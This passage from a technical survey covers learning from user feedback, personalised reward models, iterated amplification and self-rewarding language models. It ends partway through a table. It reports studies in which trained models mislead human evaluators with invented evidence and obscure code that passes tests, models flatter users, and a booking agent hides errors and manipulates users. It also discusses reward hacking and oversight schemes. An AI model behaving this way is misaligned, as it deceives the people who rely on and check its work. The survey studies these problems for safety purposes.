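Filtering had an even larger effect. Jin and colleagues discarded low-quality examples, including rewrites that the reward model scored below the original answer. Without this step, the gain from rewrites fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Filtering makes sense because some users give harmful or contradictory feedback. But the filter relies partly on a model of other people's preferences, so it may reject an unusual request that the user meant.

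In a human study, ten people preferred the RLHI models' answers to the original Llama's answers 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They judged answers to other people's requests, so the result is better evidence of general quality than of personalisation.

Like OpenClaw-RL, RLHI benefited from having more users. Training on data from 1,268 people gave better results than training on the same amount of data from ten. But the test covered many different users, which gave the more varied training group an advantage. The result doesn't show that the ten people would have been better off with a model trained on the larger group's data.

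Users in WildChat also have conflicting preferences, which the OpenClaw-RL experiment kept separate. In a sample of 5,000, 36% seemed to prefer concise answers and 50% long, informative ones. A model that learns from all of them needs some information about the current user, such as the persona.

### Learning directly from the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, removed the judge and the hint. Their method puts the user's next message straight into the prompt, with an instruction to use it as guidance, and runs the same model over its earlier answer. If the token at position $i$ had probability $p_i$ when the model wrote the answer and has probability $q_i$ with the user's message in view, its advantage is

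$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

For example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to "Is water wet?" and the model writes "YES, water is wet." The user replies "I said YES or NO only". When this reply is added to the model's context, the words after "YES" become less probable, so training discourages them. An unrelated follow-up, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, so the model learns little from it even without a judge to filter it out.

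Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method increases the user's hidden reward, meaning how much she values each answer. One assumption is that the model updates on her reply according to Bayes' rule. But a model that did this would assign bad answers a higher probability after a complaint, because a complaint is evidence that the answer was bad. In practice, the method works because the prompt includes an instruction to use the complaint as guidance. The proof therefore supports the method less strongly than the experiments do.

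In the main experiment, the researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations with about 50,000 user replies, selected for useful feedback. The original answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the data was not on-policy. Qwen3-8B improved on all the main benchmarks, mostly by one to three percentage points. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult maths and coding prompts. Training it to imitate the answers in the data instead cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9%, so the improvement must have come from the users' replies.

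Random conversations produced smaller gains, and Qwen3-8B became slightly worse at maths and coding. Filtering mattered less here than in RLHI, perhaps because irrelevant replies hardly affect training.

Kleine Buening and colleagues again had to simulate users to test personalisation. One simulated user wanted concise, casual answers suitable for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. A larger model also learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones. The judge had instructions to ignore factual accuracy, so these results don't show whether the answers remained correct.

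A model with the user's taste described in its prompt did about as well as the trained one, though training sometimes worked better. This is consistent with the near tie between OpenClaw-RL and the memory systems for single users. When a preference fits into one sentence, changing the weights seems to offer little advantage beyond a shorter prompt.

The simulations also suggest that small judges may be unreliable. Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were too unreliable to play and judge users with more complicated tastes, such as a dislike of empty praise, so the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenClaw-RL's judge has the easier task of interpreting a reply, but it has only 4 billion parameters.

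Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish helpful feedback from attempts to make the model evasive or manipulative. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's reply. In the homework example, one principle could be to follow requests about style but not to help conceal who did the work. The researchers haven't tested this, and the model would still have to recognise when a request about style is really a request for concealment.

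## Personalised reward models: using many people's ratings to learn one user's preferences

OpenClaw-RL's simulated users taught their agent faster when they shared a model, perhaps because each gave little feedback. Having little feedback from each user is also a problem for reward models. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model trained on one user's choices alone needed over 500 comparisons to reach its full performance. At 20 seconds per comparison, that would take the user almost three hours.

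Their remedy, reward factorisation, uses many people's choices to find out which qualities of an answer people care about. The system then only has to learn how much a new user cares about each one. Her reward is a weighted sum:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot f(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{u,j}\, f_j(x,y).$$

Each component $f_j$ scores one quality, such as brevity, and is the same for everyone. The weight $w_{u,j}$ is how much user $u$ values that quality, and is negative if she dislikes it. With six components, the system has to learn six numbers about her.

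### Learning two weights from three comparisons

Suppose there are two components, brevity and warmth, and the agent shows the user pairs of drafts for her email to the organisers in Lyon. Let $d_s$ be the chosen draft's scores minus the rejected draft's scores in comparison $s$. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, weights $w$ give her choice a probability of $\sigma(w \cdot d_s)$. The system looks for the weights that maximise

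$$\sum_s \log \sigma(w \cdot d_s) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, the weights would grow forever whenever some combination of them fits all her choices, as happens here. The table shows the estimates for $\lambda = 0.5$.

| She chose | She rejected | Difference in brevity | Difference in warmth | Brevity weight so far | Warmth weight so far |
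|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, cool | Long, cool | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Long, warm | Long, cool | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Short, cool | Long, warm | 1 | −1 | 1.10 | 0.26 |

The first two choices show that she likes both brevity and warmth, and the third shows that she cares more about brevity. With the final weights, the system predicts that she would choose a short, cool draft over a long, warm one 70% of the time. She would prefer a draft that is one point longer only if it were more than four points warmer.

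The system also chooses which pair to show next. For a pair with difference $d$, it calculates the uncertainty

$$\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, d_s d_s^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $p_s$ is the probability that the current weights give to her choice in comparison $s$. The result is large for kinds of difference that earlier questions didn't cover. After the first comparison in the table, it is 1.18 for a one-point difference in brevity and 1.41 for a one-point difference in warmth, so the next question should be about warmth. After the second, a pair that differs by one point on both has the highest value, 1.66. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

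### Where the components come from

To find the components, Shenfeld and colleagues put the choices into a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers. Singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra method, finds a few patterns that together reproduce most of the table. One pattern might be that people who choose the shorter answer in one column tend to do so in many others. A neural network learns to predict these patterns from the text, so it can score new answers. Further training adjusts the network and everyone's weights together to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

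Starting from random values instead made the results much less reliable. Many combinations of components and weights give the same predictions (for example, doubling every component and halving every weight leaves them unchanged), and training can easily get stuck in a bad combination.

Nobody has to name the components in advance. When GPT-4 compared the answers with the highest and lowest scores, it described some components as "formal or informal" and "concise or elaborate". But the components can only capture differences among the people in the table. If none of them minded early trains, no set of weights can represent this user's dislike of them, and a note in the agent's memory would work better.

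The method also needs many people to judge the same pairs, and few datasets include this. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used simulated users, including 84 with two preferences each, such as for concise and formal answers. For new users like these, a language model rated the personalised answers above ordinary ones 77% of the time after five comparisons, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. Ten to twenty comparisons seem to be enough when the preferences are this simple.

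The researchers then tested the same components on 28 volunteers, all graduate students and postdocs at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. The system learned the volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a personalised one. To make the personalised answer, GPT-4o rewrote its ordinary answer in various styles, and the system picked the version with the highest reward for that volunteer. Volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some nearly always preferred it, while others were almost indifferent.

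This is encouraging for 15 answers' worth of feedback, but the study didn't compare the personalised rewrites with rewrites chosen for the average volunteer, so some of the 67% may come from styles that nearly everyone in this group liked.

### Why one averaged reward fails

Suppose 70% of raters always prefer a short answer and 30% always prefer a long one. The single reward function that best fits their choices scores the short answer higher by $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. If the model starts out equally likely to write either and training uses a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy writes the short answer 99.98% of the time, so the 30% who prefer long answers almost never get one.

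A reward model that averages users' preferences can suit none of them. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, simulated a maze in which different users wanted the agent to go to different places. With one averaged reward, the agent learned to go to a place that no user wanted.

Their alternative, variational preference learning, uses a network called an encoder to read a few of a user's comparisons, $C$, and produce a probability distribution $q(z \mid C)$ over a vector $z$ that represents her preferences. The reward model then scores each answer given $z$. Training maximises

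$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C)}\big[\log P(\text{her choice} \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big].$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of another choice by the same user. The second keeps the distribution close to a fixed starting distribution $p(z)$ unless her comparisons support a different one. For a new user, the encoder processes her answers in a single pass, without fitting any weights. The reward can also be a nonlinear function of $z$, whereas reward factorisation allows only a weighted sum.

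Poddar and colleagues tested their method on two simulated users, one who preferred helpful answers and one who preferred honest ones. They kept only the pairs of answers on which the two users disagreed, so a single reward model for both could hardly do better than guessing. With Llama-2-7B, the single model predicted 47% of choices correctly, and their method predicted 76%. With four simulated users and a smaller language model, the figures were 53% and 61%.

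Reward factorisation, the simpler weighted sum, seems to benefit more from additional answers. In Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, the two methods were about equal after five answers, but variational preference learning stopped improving after ten answers, at 80%, while reward factorisation continued to 85%.

### What 1,500 people preferred

To study real disagreement, researchers need to know who gave each rating, but most feedback datasets don't record this. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries about their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI. Participants then talked to 21 language models, often about their values or controversial topics. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

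Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual and fluent. They disagreed widely about how important it was for a model to reflect their values (mean 54 out of 100, standard deviation 26). People who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, also rated answers differently, so the disagreement didn't come only from their choice of topics. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite out of four.

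Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone. When the group was 100 white Americans instead of a representative 100, the US population seemed better off on average, but non-white Americans were worse off. PRISM overrepresents white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English. A later dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,000 comparisons in several languages from representative samples in five countries.

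Two years later, 530 of the PRISM participants returned for an experiment that Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *PRISM-X*. Each participant talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which:

- the ordinary model;
- a model tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings;
- a model tuned on the same ratings that also used a short code learned from that participant's own ratings;
- a model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

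The personal code was a weighted mix of shared components, much as in reward factorisation, but it influenced the model directly instead of through a reward model. Compared with the ordinary model, participants rated the model tuned on everyone's ratings 4.3 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, and the personalised model 5.8 points higher. Tuning on everyone's ratings therefore achieved about three quarters of the improvement without personalisation. Adding the description to the prompt lowered ratings by 3.6 points, largely because the model then wrote shorter answers.

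The experiment also casts doubt on tests with simulated users. GPT-4o read each participant's real conversations and ranked the four models in that participant's place. It reproduced the average ranking fairly well, but picked the participant's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own scores agreed with their first choice 69% of the time. The simulation was therefore weak at predicting individual preferences, which is what a personalised reward model has to do.

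### When raters miss the mistakes

Pooling ratings doesn't help if most raters miss the same mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval, then tested whether people could still recognise wrong answers.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, made without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of chatbot answers. In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote programs to solve difficult problems. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.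 This imitated the simple checks that people had used in a pilot study.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer in the reading task, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. The answers covered 250 questions per task and came from models before and after training. The judges did not know which model had written each answer.

| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
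|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the models' answers were correct hardly more often than before. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. Their effort hadn't dropped, since they used the full three minutes in the reading task and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. But the trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read, some of which were wrong but passed every test an evaluator wrote.

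When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less, so the problem seems to be the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and the time limits tight, and expert raters given an afternoon might have done much better. However, a user checking her agent's work may spend less than three minutes on it.

Later work suggests that the bias depends on who rates the answers and how. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three datasets agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%. In Community Alignment, the figures were 16% and 14%. When a user made an unjustified claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's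 voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, but Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these ratings or repeat Wen and colleagues' test, but their results suggest that developers could reduce the problem by choosing raters and instructions more carefully.

### What should other people's judgements decide?

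Other people's ratings can serve as a first guess at what the user wants. They can also supply knowledge she lacks, or limit what she can train the agent to do. People who accept one of these uses may reject another.

A first guess is useful because a new user has given no feedback, and PRISM-X shows how much pooled ratings can do without any from that user. The penalty in Shenfeld and colleagues' reward factorisation pulls a new user's weights towards zero. Replacing $\lVert w \rVert^2$ with $\lVert w - \bar{w} \rVert^2$, where $\bar{w}$ holds the average person's weights, would make the average person the starting point. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing methods estimate each user's weights in isolation and ignore patterns shared between users. A first guess will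 be wrong more often for people with unusual tastes, who then have to give more feedback to correct it.

Other people's knowledge matters when the user can't judge an answer herself. If she doesn't know whether nine minutes is enough to change stations in Paris, her thumbs-up can't teach the agent that. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators show that ordinary raters may not know either. A rating from one person who has made the connection is more useful than a hundred guesses, so this argument favours experts and fact-checking over counting votes.

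One argument for limiting personalisation is that a user's preferences can harm her or someone else, such as the teacher in the OpenClaw-RL homework example. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" feedback, for instance when people want chatbots to act human despite evidence that this is harmful. Under reward factorisation, a user who rejects every correction could give accuracy a negative weight. A developer could keep accuracy and harm to others out of the weighted sum and require every answer to reach a minimum score on both.

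The main objection is that majority ratings erase minority preferences. If most raters come from one culture, a minimum score for politeness may rule out the directness that people elsewhere expect. RLHI's filter carries a similar risk for users with unusual requests. The objection is much stronger when ratings set a limit the user can't change than when they provide a first guess she can correct with her own answers.

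Limits on personalisation are therefore easier to defend when they are based on harm to identifiable people than when they reflect what most raters like, but some cases are still difficult. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who talked to a flattering chatbot were less willing to apologise after a quarrel. An agent that takes its user's side may be following her preferences, but the other person in the quarrel also has a stake in the advice. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recommend showing how raters disagree before combining their judgements, which would at least make clear whose view a limit represents.

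### Do personalised reward models increase sycophancy?

The best evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether personalisation makes sycophancy worse is indirect. In PRISM-X, a language model scored the answers for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10. The two fine-tuned models scored 0.5 points higher than the others, and 0.6 points higher on attempts to build a personal relationship with the user. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of either trait. With answer length and the other measured traits held constant, one extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher. By that estimate, sycophancy accounts for about one of the four to six points that fine-tuning added. These results group the personalised model with the one tuned on everyone's ratings, so they don't separate the effect of personalisation from that of fine-tuning in general.

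Personal information in the prompt can make models more likely to agree with users when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, written to elicit this kind of agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Using someone else's profile made little difference, so the effect depended on the information being about that user. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, though not in Llama 4 Scout.

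A personalised reward could have a more uneven effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak average preference for agreement, but an average can combine people who like being agreed with and people who dislike it. Reward factorisation might turn agreement into a component, with a high weight for the first group and a negative one for the second. Agents would then flatter the first group more than a shared model does and the second group less, and the average amount of flattery might not change. To test this, researchers would have to compare personalised and shared models trained on the same ratings, and report sycophancy separately for the users who reward it. Kirk and colleagues already have such a pair of models and each participant's ratings.

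## Copies as judges: from amplification to self-rewarding models

Wen and colleagues' evaluators often accepted wrong answers when they had only a few minutes to check them. A copy of the agent could check the same answers repeatedly. Developers and theorists have proposed using copies to help a person judge, to apply principles written by people, and to score answers on their own. The less that people contribute, the more the result depends on whether a copy can notice the agent's mistakes.

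### Iterated amplification: a person and several copies

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) looked for a way to train agents on tasks that no person can judge alone. They warned that an agent rewarded for user-reported satisfaction might keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings, and Williams and colleagues' booking agent later did both.

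Their proposal, iterated amplification, lets a person consult several copies of the current agent. The person splits a question into parts, gives each part to a copy and combines the answers. The next agent then learns to give the combined answer directly. If $H$ is the person and $A_t$ is the agent after round $t$, then

$$A_{t+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(H, A_t)\big),$$

where "Amplify" is the person working with the copies and "Distill" trains one model to reproduce the team's answers.

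Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme, uses a personal assistant as its example. One copy of the assistant finds a time for the client's weekly meeting, another chooses lunch, a third balances the budget, and a person combines the results. A commenter on the summary calculated that if the first agent is useless and the person always consults two copies, the agent after $n$ rounds imitates a team of $2^n - 1$ people. After ten rounds, that is 1,023 people.

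The Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, using its network many times to search for a good move and then training the network to predict the result of the search. Unlike a game of Go, a trip to Lyon has no rules that determine whether it went well, so in iterated amplification that standard has to come from how the person combines the copies' answers. One copy might compare trains and another might measure walking distances, but the user decides whether an extra hour of sleep is worth 40 euros. The next agent should learn this trade-off along with the facts about trains.

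To save the person's time, Christiano and colleagues ran four processes in parallel:

1. The person answers some questions with help from the copies, and the software records every decision.
2. A second model learns to predict these decisions.
3. The second model takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the copies.
4. The agent trains on those answers.

They tested the method on five kinds of algorithmic puzzle. In one, the agent sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to find where an item ends up after many shuffles. To find the item's position after 12 shuffles, the team asks where it is after six, then asks where an item in that position goes after six more. The team can look up the result of a single shuffle, but nobody gives the agent the correct answers to the harder questions.

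The agents learned all five tasks, with at most modestly more training steps than agents that learned from correct answers. Training took 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits up questions, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. However, a hand-written program stood in for the person, and every puzzle had a known way to split it up. The experiment shows that this kind of training can be stable without an outside score, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that people can split up real tasks.

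### How errors build up over many rounds

In the puzzle experiments, the agent was always less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was also slightly less accurate on each harder level than the agent was on the level below, because the team needed several correct answers. If two answers are each correct 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both are correct about 90% of the time.

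The same can happen to the agent's intentions. Suppose each round has a 99% chance of preserving the agent's tendency to do what its user wants, and nothing corrects a failure. The chance that this tendency survives 100 rounds is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Even at 99.9% per round, the chance is only about 90%.

Christiano therefore proposed a correction step called reliability amplification. Three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote. If two good copies can always recognise and outvote a bad one, the vote fails only when at least two copies fail. The table assumes that each copy fails 1% of the time.

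| Correction in each round | Chance of failure per round | Chance of surviving 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| Vote, with independent failures | 0.03% | 97% |
| Vote, with half of each copy's failures shared by all three | 0.51% | 60% |
| Vote, with all failures shared | 1% | 37% |

Voting helps a lot when the copies fail independently but doesn't help when they always fail together. Three copies with the same weights will share many failures, so the second row overstates how much voting helps. Christiano also noted that good copies may propose different good actions and struggle to agree on one, and that a bad copy could sway the outcome if it were much more capable than the others.

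### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on AI alignment since the early 2000s, argued that the scheme would fail because a system made of well-meaning parts needn't be well-meaning as a whole. If kind people each carry out one step of a computation and nobody sees the whole, their kindness has no effect on what the computation does.

Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming a system made of good parts is always good. In his view, an agent becomes misaligned because something in the system optimises for the wrong result. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat the process.

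Yudkowsky doubted that such a combination could be both safe and capable. In the version he criticised, each copy works for at most a day. He asked how copies that can learn basic algebra in a day could together invent an advanced optimisation method for neural networks. He argued that they could operate a larger program that understands the method without understanding it themselves, but then their good intentions wouldn't carry over to that program. Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and hoped to settle this with experiments on simple tasks. The 2018 puzzles don't settle the question, because their designers knew in advance how to divide each one.

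They also discussed how closely the agent must imitate the person. Yudkowsky accepted that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, and found this the most interesting part of the idea. But he thought perfect imitation would take more ability than outperforming the person, just as it is harder to play Go exactly like a famous master than to beat him. An imperfect imitation could pass every test and still do something extra. His example was a program that solves a Rubik's cube but also uses the computer's memory to send out phone signals, which a test of whether it solves the cube wouldn't reveal.

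Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't realistic. He hoped to catch hidden side effects by having the amplified team, which should be more capable than the agent it trains, inspect how the agent reached its answer, and by searching for situations in which the agent would behave especially badly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a version in which the team repeatedly inspects the model during training. Christiano said that if either kind of check proved impossible, he would largely give up on the approach.

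Whether errors build up or shrink depends partly on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it. Christiano argued that an agent that roughly understands its user knows she would want its remaining mistakes fixed, so it would help fix them and build successors that do the same. Small errors would then shrink over the rounds. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* contrasts this with an older idea of corrigibility, in which engineers get the chance to repair an agent's other faults, but nothing restores its corrigibility if that fails.

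Christiano offered a prize for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. According to *Prize for probable problems*, the largest award, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for a post and discussion that covered, among other things, the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. For example, if a copy is asked to list what makes a particular person feel guilty, the request doesn't show whether the team will use the list to write a tactful email or a manipulative one.

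The objections remain serious for very capable agents, but most have less force for an assistant that books trains, because the user can still understand the whole plan. The greater obstacle there is the effort required of the user, who may prefer to book the trip herself if she has to split up the planning and combine six reports.

### Constitutional AI: people write the principles

Constitutional AI, a two-stage method that Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2022, replaced people's judgements of harm with a model's judgements based on written principles.

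The first stage starts with a model already trained on people's ratings to be helpful. The model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticises each reply using a principle drawn from a short list and rewrites it. After several rewrites with different principles, a pretrained model is trained on the final versions.

In the second stage, the resulting model writes two answers to each prompt. A language model reads both answers and one of the principles, then chooses the less harmful answer. If it gives answer A a probability of 80%, that probability becomes the label for the pair. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits this label exactly when its score for A is $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ higher than its score for B. The developers then use this reward model to train the policy with reinforcement learning.

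People still wrote the principles and many of the prompts. They also supplied all the comparisons about helpfulness, which went into the same reward model as the AI's comparisons about harm, and they decided when the training had gone too far. Some overtrained models answered most harmful prompts with stock reassurances that the user was valued and cared for. The reward model evidently scored these answers highly, though a reader would soon notice the pattern.

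*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 comparison by Lee and colleagues in which feedback from a model performed about as well as feedback from people.

A principle only helps if the judge can recognise when the agent has broken it. A judge with access to the tool's output could easily apply a principle such as "Never say that a booking succeeded unless the tool confirmed it." The principle "Don't discourage the user from booking in order to hide an error" is harder to apply, and Williams and colleagues' filter let much of this steering through.

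### Self-rewarding models: one round of training

In Constitutional AI, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. Yuan and colleagues wanted the judge to improve too, because a fixed judge could limit how good the policy becomes. They used one model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, both to write answers and to score them.

The model first learned from 3,200 good answers that people had written. It also learned to judge from 1,630 examples, in which a model had scored several answers and ranked them in the same order as people had. One round of self-rewarding training then went as follows:

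1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts modelled on existing ones.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 three times, with a short justification, and the software averaged the scores.
4. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair. If they had the same score, the researchers dropped them.
5. DPO trained the model to prefer the better answer in each pair.

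For example, if the four answers to one prompt received average scores of 3.0, 4.3, 4.0 and 2.3, the second answer would become the preferred one and the fourth the rejected one. The training did not check whether a person would have agreed with this choice.

Yuan and colleagues call the starting model the first iteration, so their three iterations include two rounds of self-rewarding training. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

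| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with people on which of two answers is better | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became 2.3 times as long. Judges often rate longer answers higher, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the improvement. Three of the researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written each one, and again preferred the later versions. This makes it less likely that the whole gain comes from how GPT-4 judges answers, but the test was small, and people can favour long answers too.

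The model's judgement improved much less than its win rate. Before it saw any examples of judging, it agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. Learning from examples that matched people's rankings raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of training on its own preferences added only three more points. Most of its skill as a judge therefore came from human data.

The wording of the judge's instructions mattered even more. Yuan and colleagues told the judge to give one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. When the untrained judge instead had to choose one of five descriptions of overall quality, its agreement with people fell from 65.1% to 26.6%. Choosing the better wording was another human contribution. The researchers also used Claude 2, an outside model, to compare saved versions during training and decide when to stop.

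Self-rewarding training hardly helped with maths and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it mainly taught the model to make better use of what it already knew. They didn't test the trained models for safety or look for reward hacking, and left both to later work.

### Training the judge as well

Meta-Rewarding, which Tianhao Wu and colleagues at Meta published later in 2024, gave the model a third role. The model writes answers, judges them, then compares two of its judgements of the same answer and picks the better one. These choices provide pairs for training the model to judge, just as its scores provide pairs for training it to answer. Yuan and colleagues' method did not train the judge directly after the initial examples.

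Wu and colleagues also addressed the growing length of answers by choosing a short one as the preferred answer when several had nearly the best score. Their model, trained from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 39.4%, after a statistical correction for answer length. This is better evidence of improvement than the first study's figures, but the third role has no outside standard either. A model that confuses confidence with accuracy when it judges an answer may do the same when it compares two judgements.

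*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in maths. The model judges each step of a solution instead of giving the whole solution one score. Each judgment then covers less, and a wrong step is easier to find than the reason a long proof seems unconvincing.

Another problem is that a model trained this way contains two rewards that may disagree: the score it writes for an answer, and the reward that DPO implies through the change in that answer's probability. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains the model to make such internal signals agree. Agreement should make the training less noisy, but two signals from the same weights can also both be wrong in the same way.

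### Rubrics and outside checks in 2025 and 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model, in July 2025. For tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer, the model's own comparisons served as a reward in training. The model wrote several answers, and a version of it acting as critic compared them using lists of criteria called rubrics. Some rubrics covered general qualities such as clarity and staying on topic. Others targeted reward hacking, for example by forbidding answers that open with praise for the user or explain why they are good. Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of task.

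Moonshot kept training the critic on tasks with checkable results, such as maths and code, hoping that learning to recognise correct solutions would also make it judge essays more carefully. This training gives the critic an outside standard, though accuracy on code may not carry over to judging tone. Moonshot warned that the rubrics could favour confident answers even when the question called for doubt.

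DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, applied a similar idea to mathematical proofs. Experts scored proofs, and a model learned to reproduce their scores. This model could get a good reward by giving a bad proof a low score for an invented reason, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the faults it listed were real. The model that wrote proofs also assessed its own work and earned more when its assessment was accurate, so admitting a gap in a proof was better than falsely claiming the proof was complete. A personal agent could earn a reward in the same way for admitting that it hadn't checked the connection in Paris.

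*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviewed self-improving systems and found that the most advanced still depended on external benchmarks and on criteria that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites the code around its language model and uses benchmark results to decide which changes to keep. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, from 2026, the evaluators change along with the agents, but only within limited periods that keep the training signal stable. Yang and colleagues' definition of self-improvement allows outside judges and programs that check answers, as long as the loop runs without continuous human work.

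### When checking is easier than producing

A copy can improve the agent when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding an integral can take ingenuity, but anyone who knows the rules can check the result by differentiating it. Finding a hotel near the venue for under 600 euros in total may take dozens of searches, while checking one proposal takes a map and some addition.

A small calculation shows how good the judge has to be. Suppose the agent answers correctly with probability $p$ and writes two independent answers. When one is right and the other wrong, the judge picks the right one with probability $a$. The chosen answer is correct with probability

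$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)a,$$

which improves on a single answer by

$$2p(1-p)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The judge helps only if $a$ is above 50%, but it doesn't need to write the right answer itself. The gain also disappears when $p$ is 0, because no judge can choose a correct answer that the agent never writes. Either problem could explain Yuan and colleagues' weak results in maths, since a 2023 model may rarely have solved the harder problems and may not have recognised a correct solution when it wrote one.

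An average can hide questions on which the judge makes things worse. Suppose the agent is right half the time on every question. The judge picks the right answer 90% of the time on 80% of questions. On the other 20%, it shares a misconception with the agent and picks the right answer only 10% of the time.

| Questions | Correct before judging | Correct after judging |
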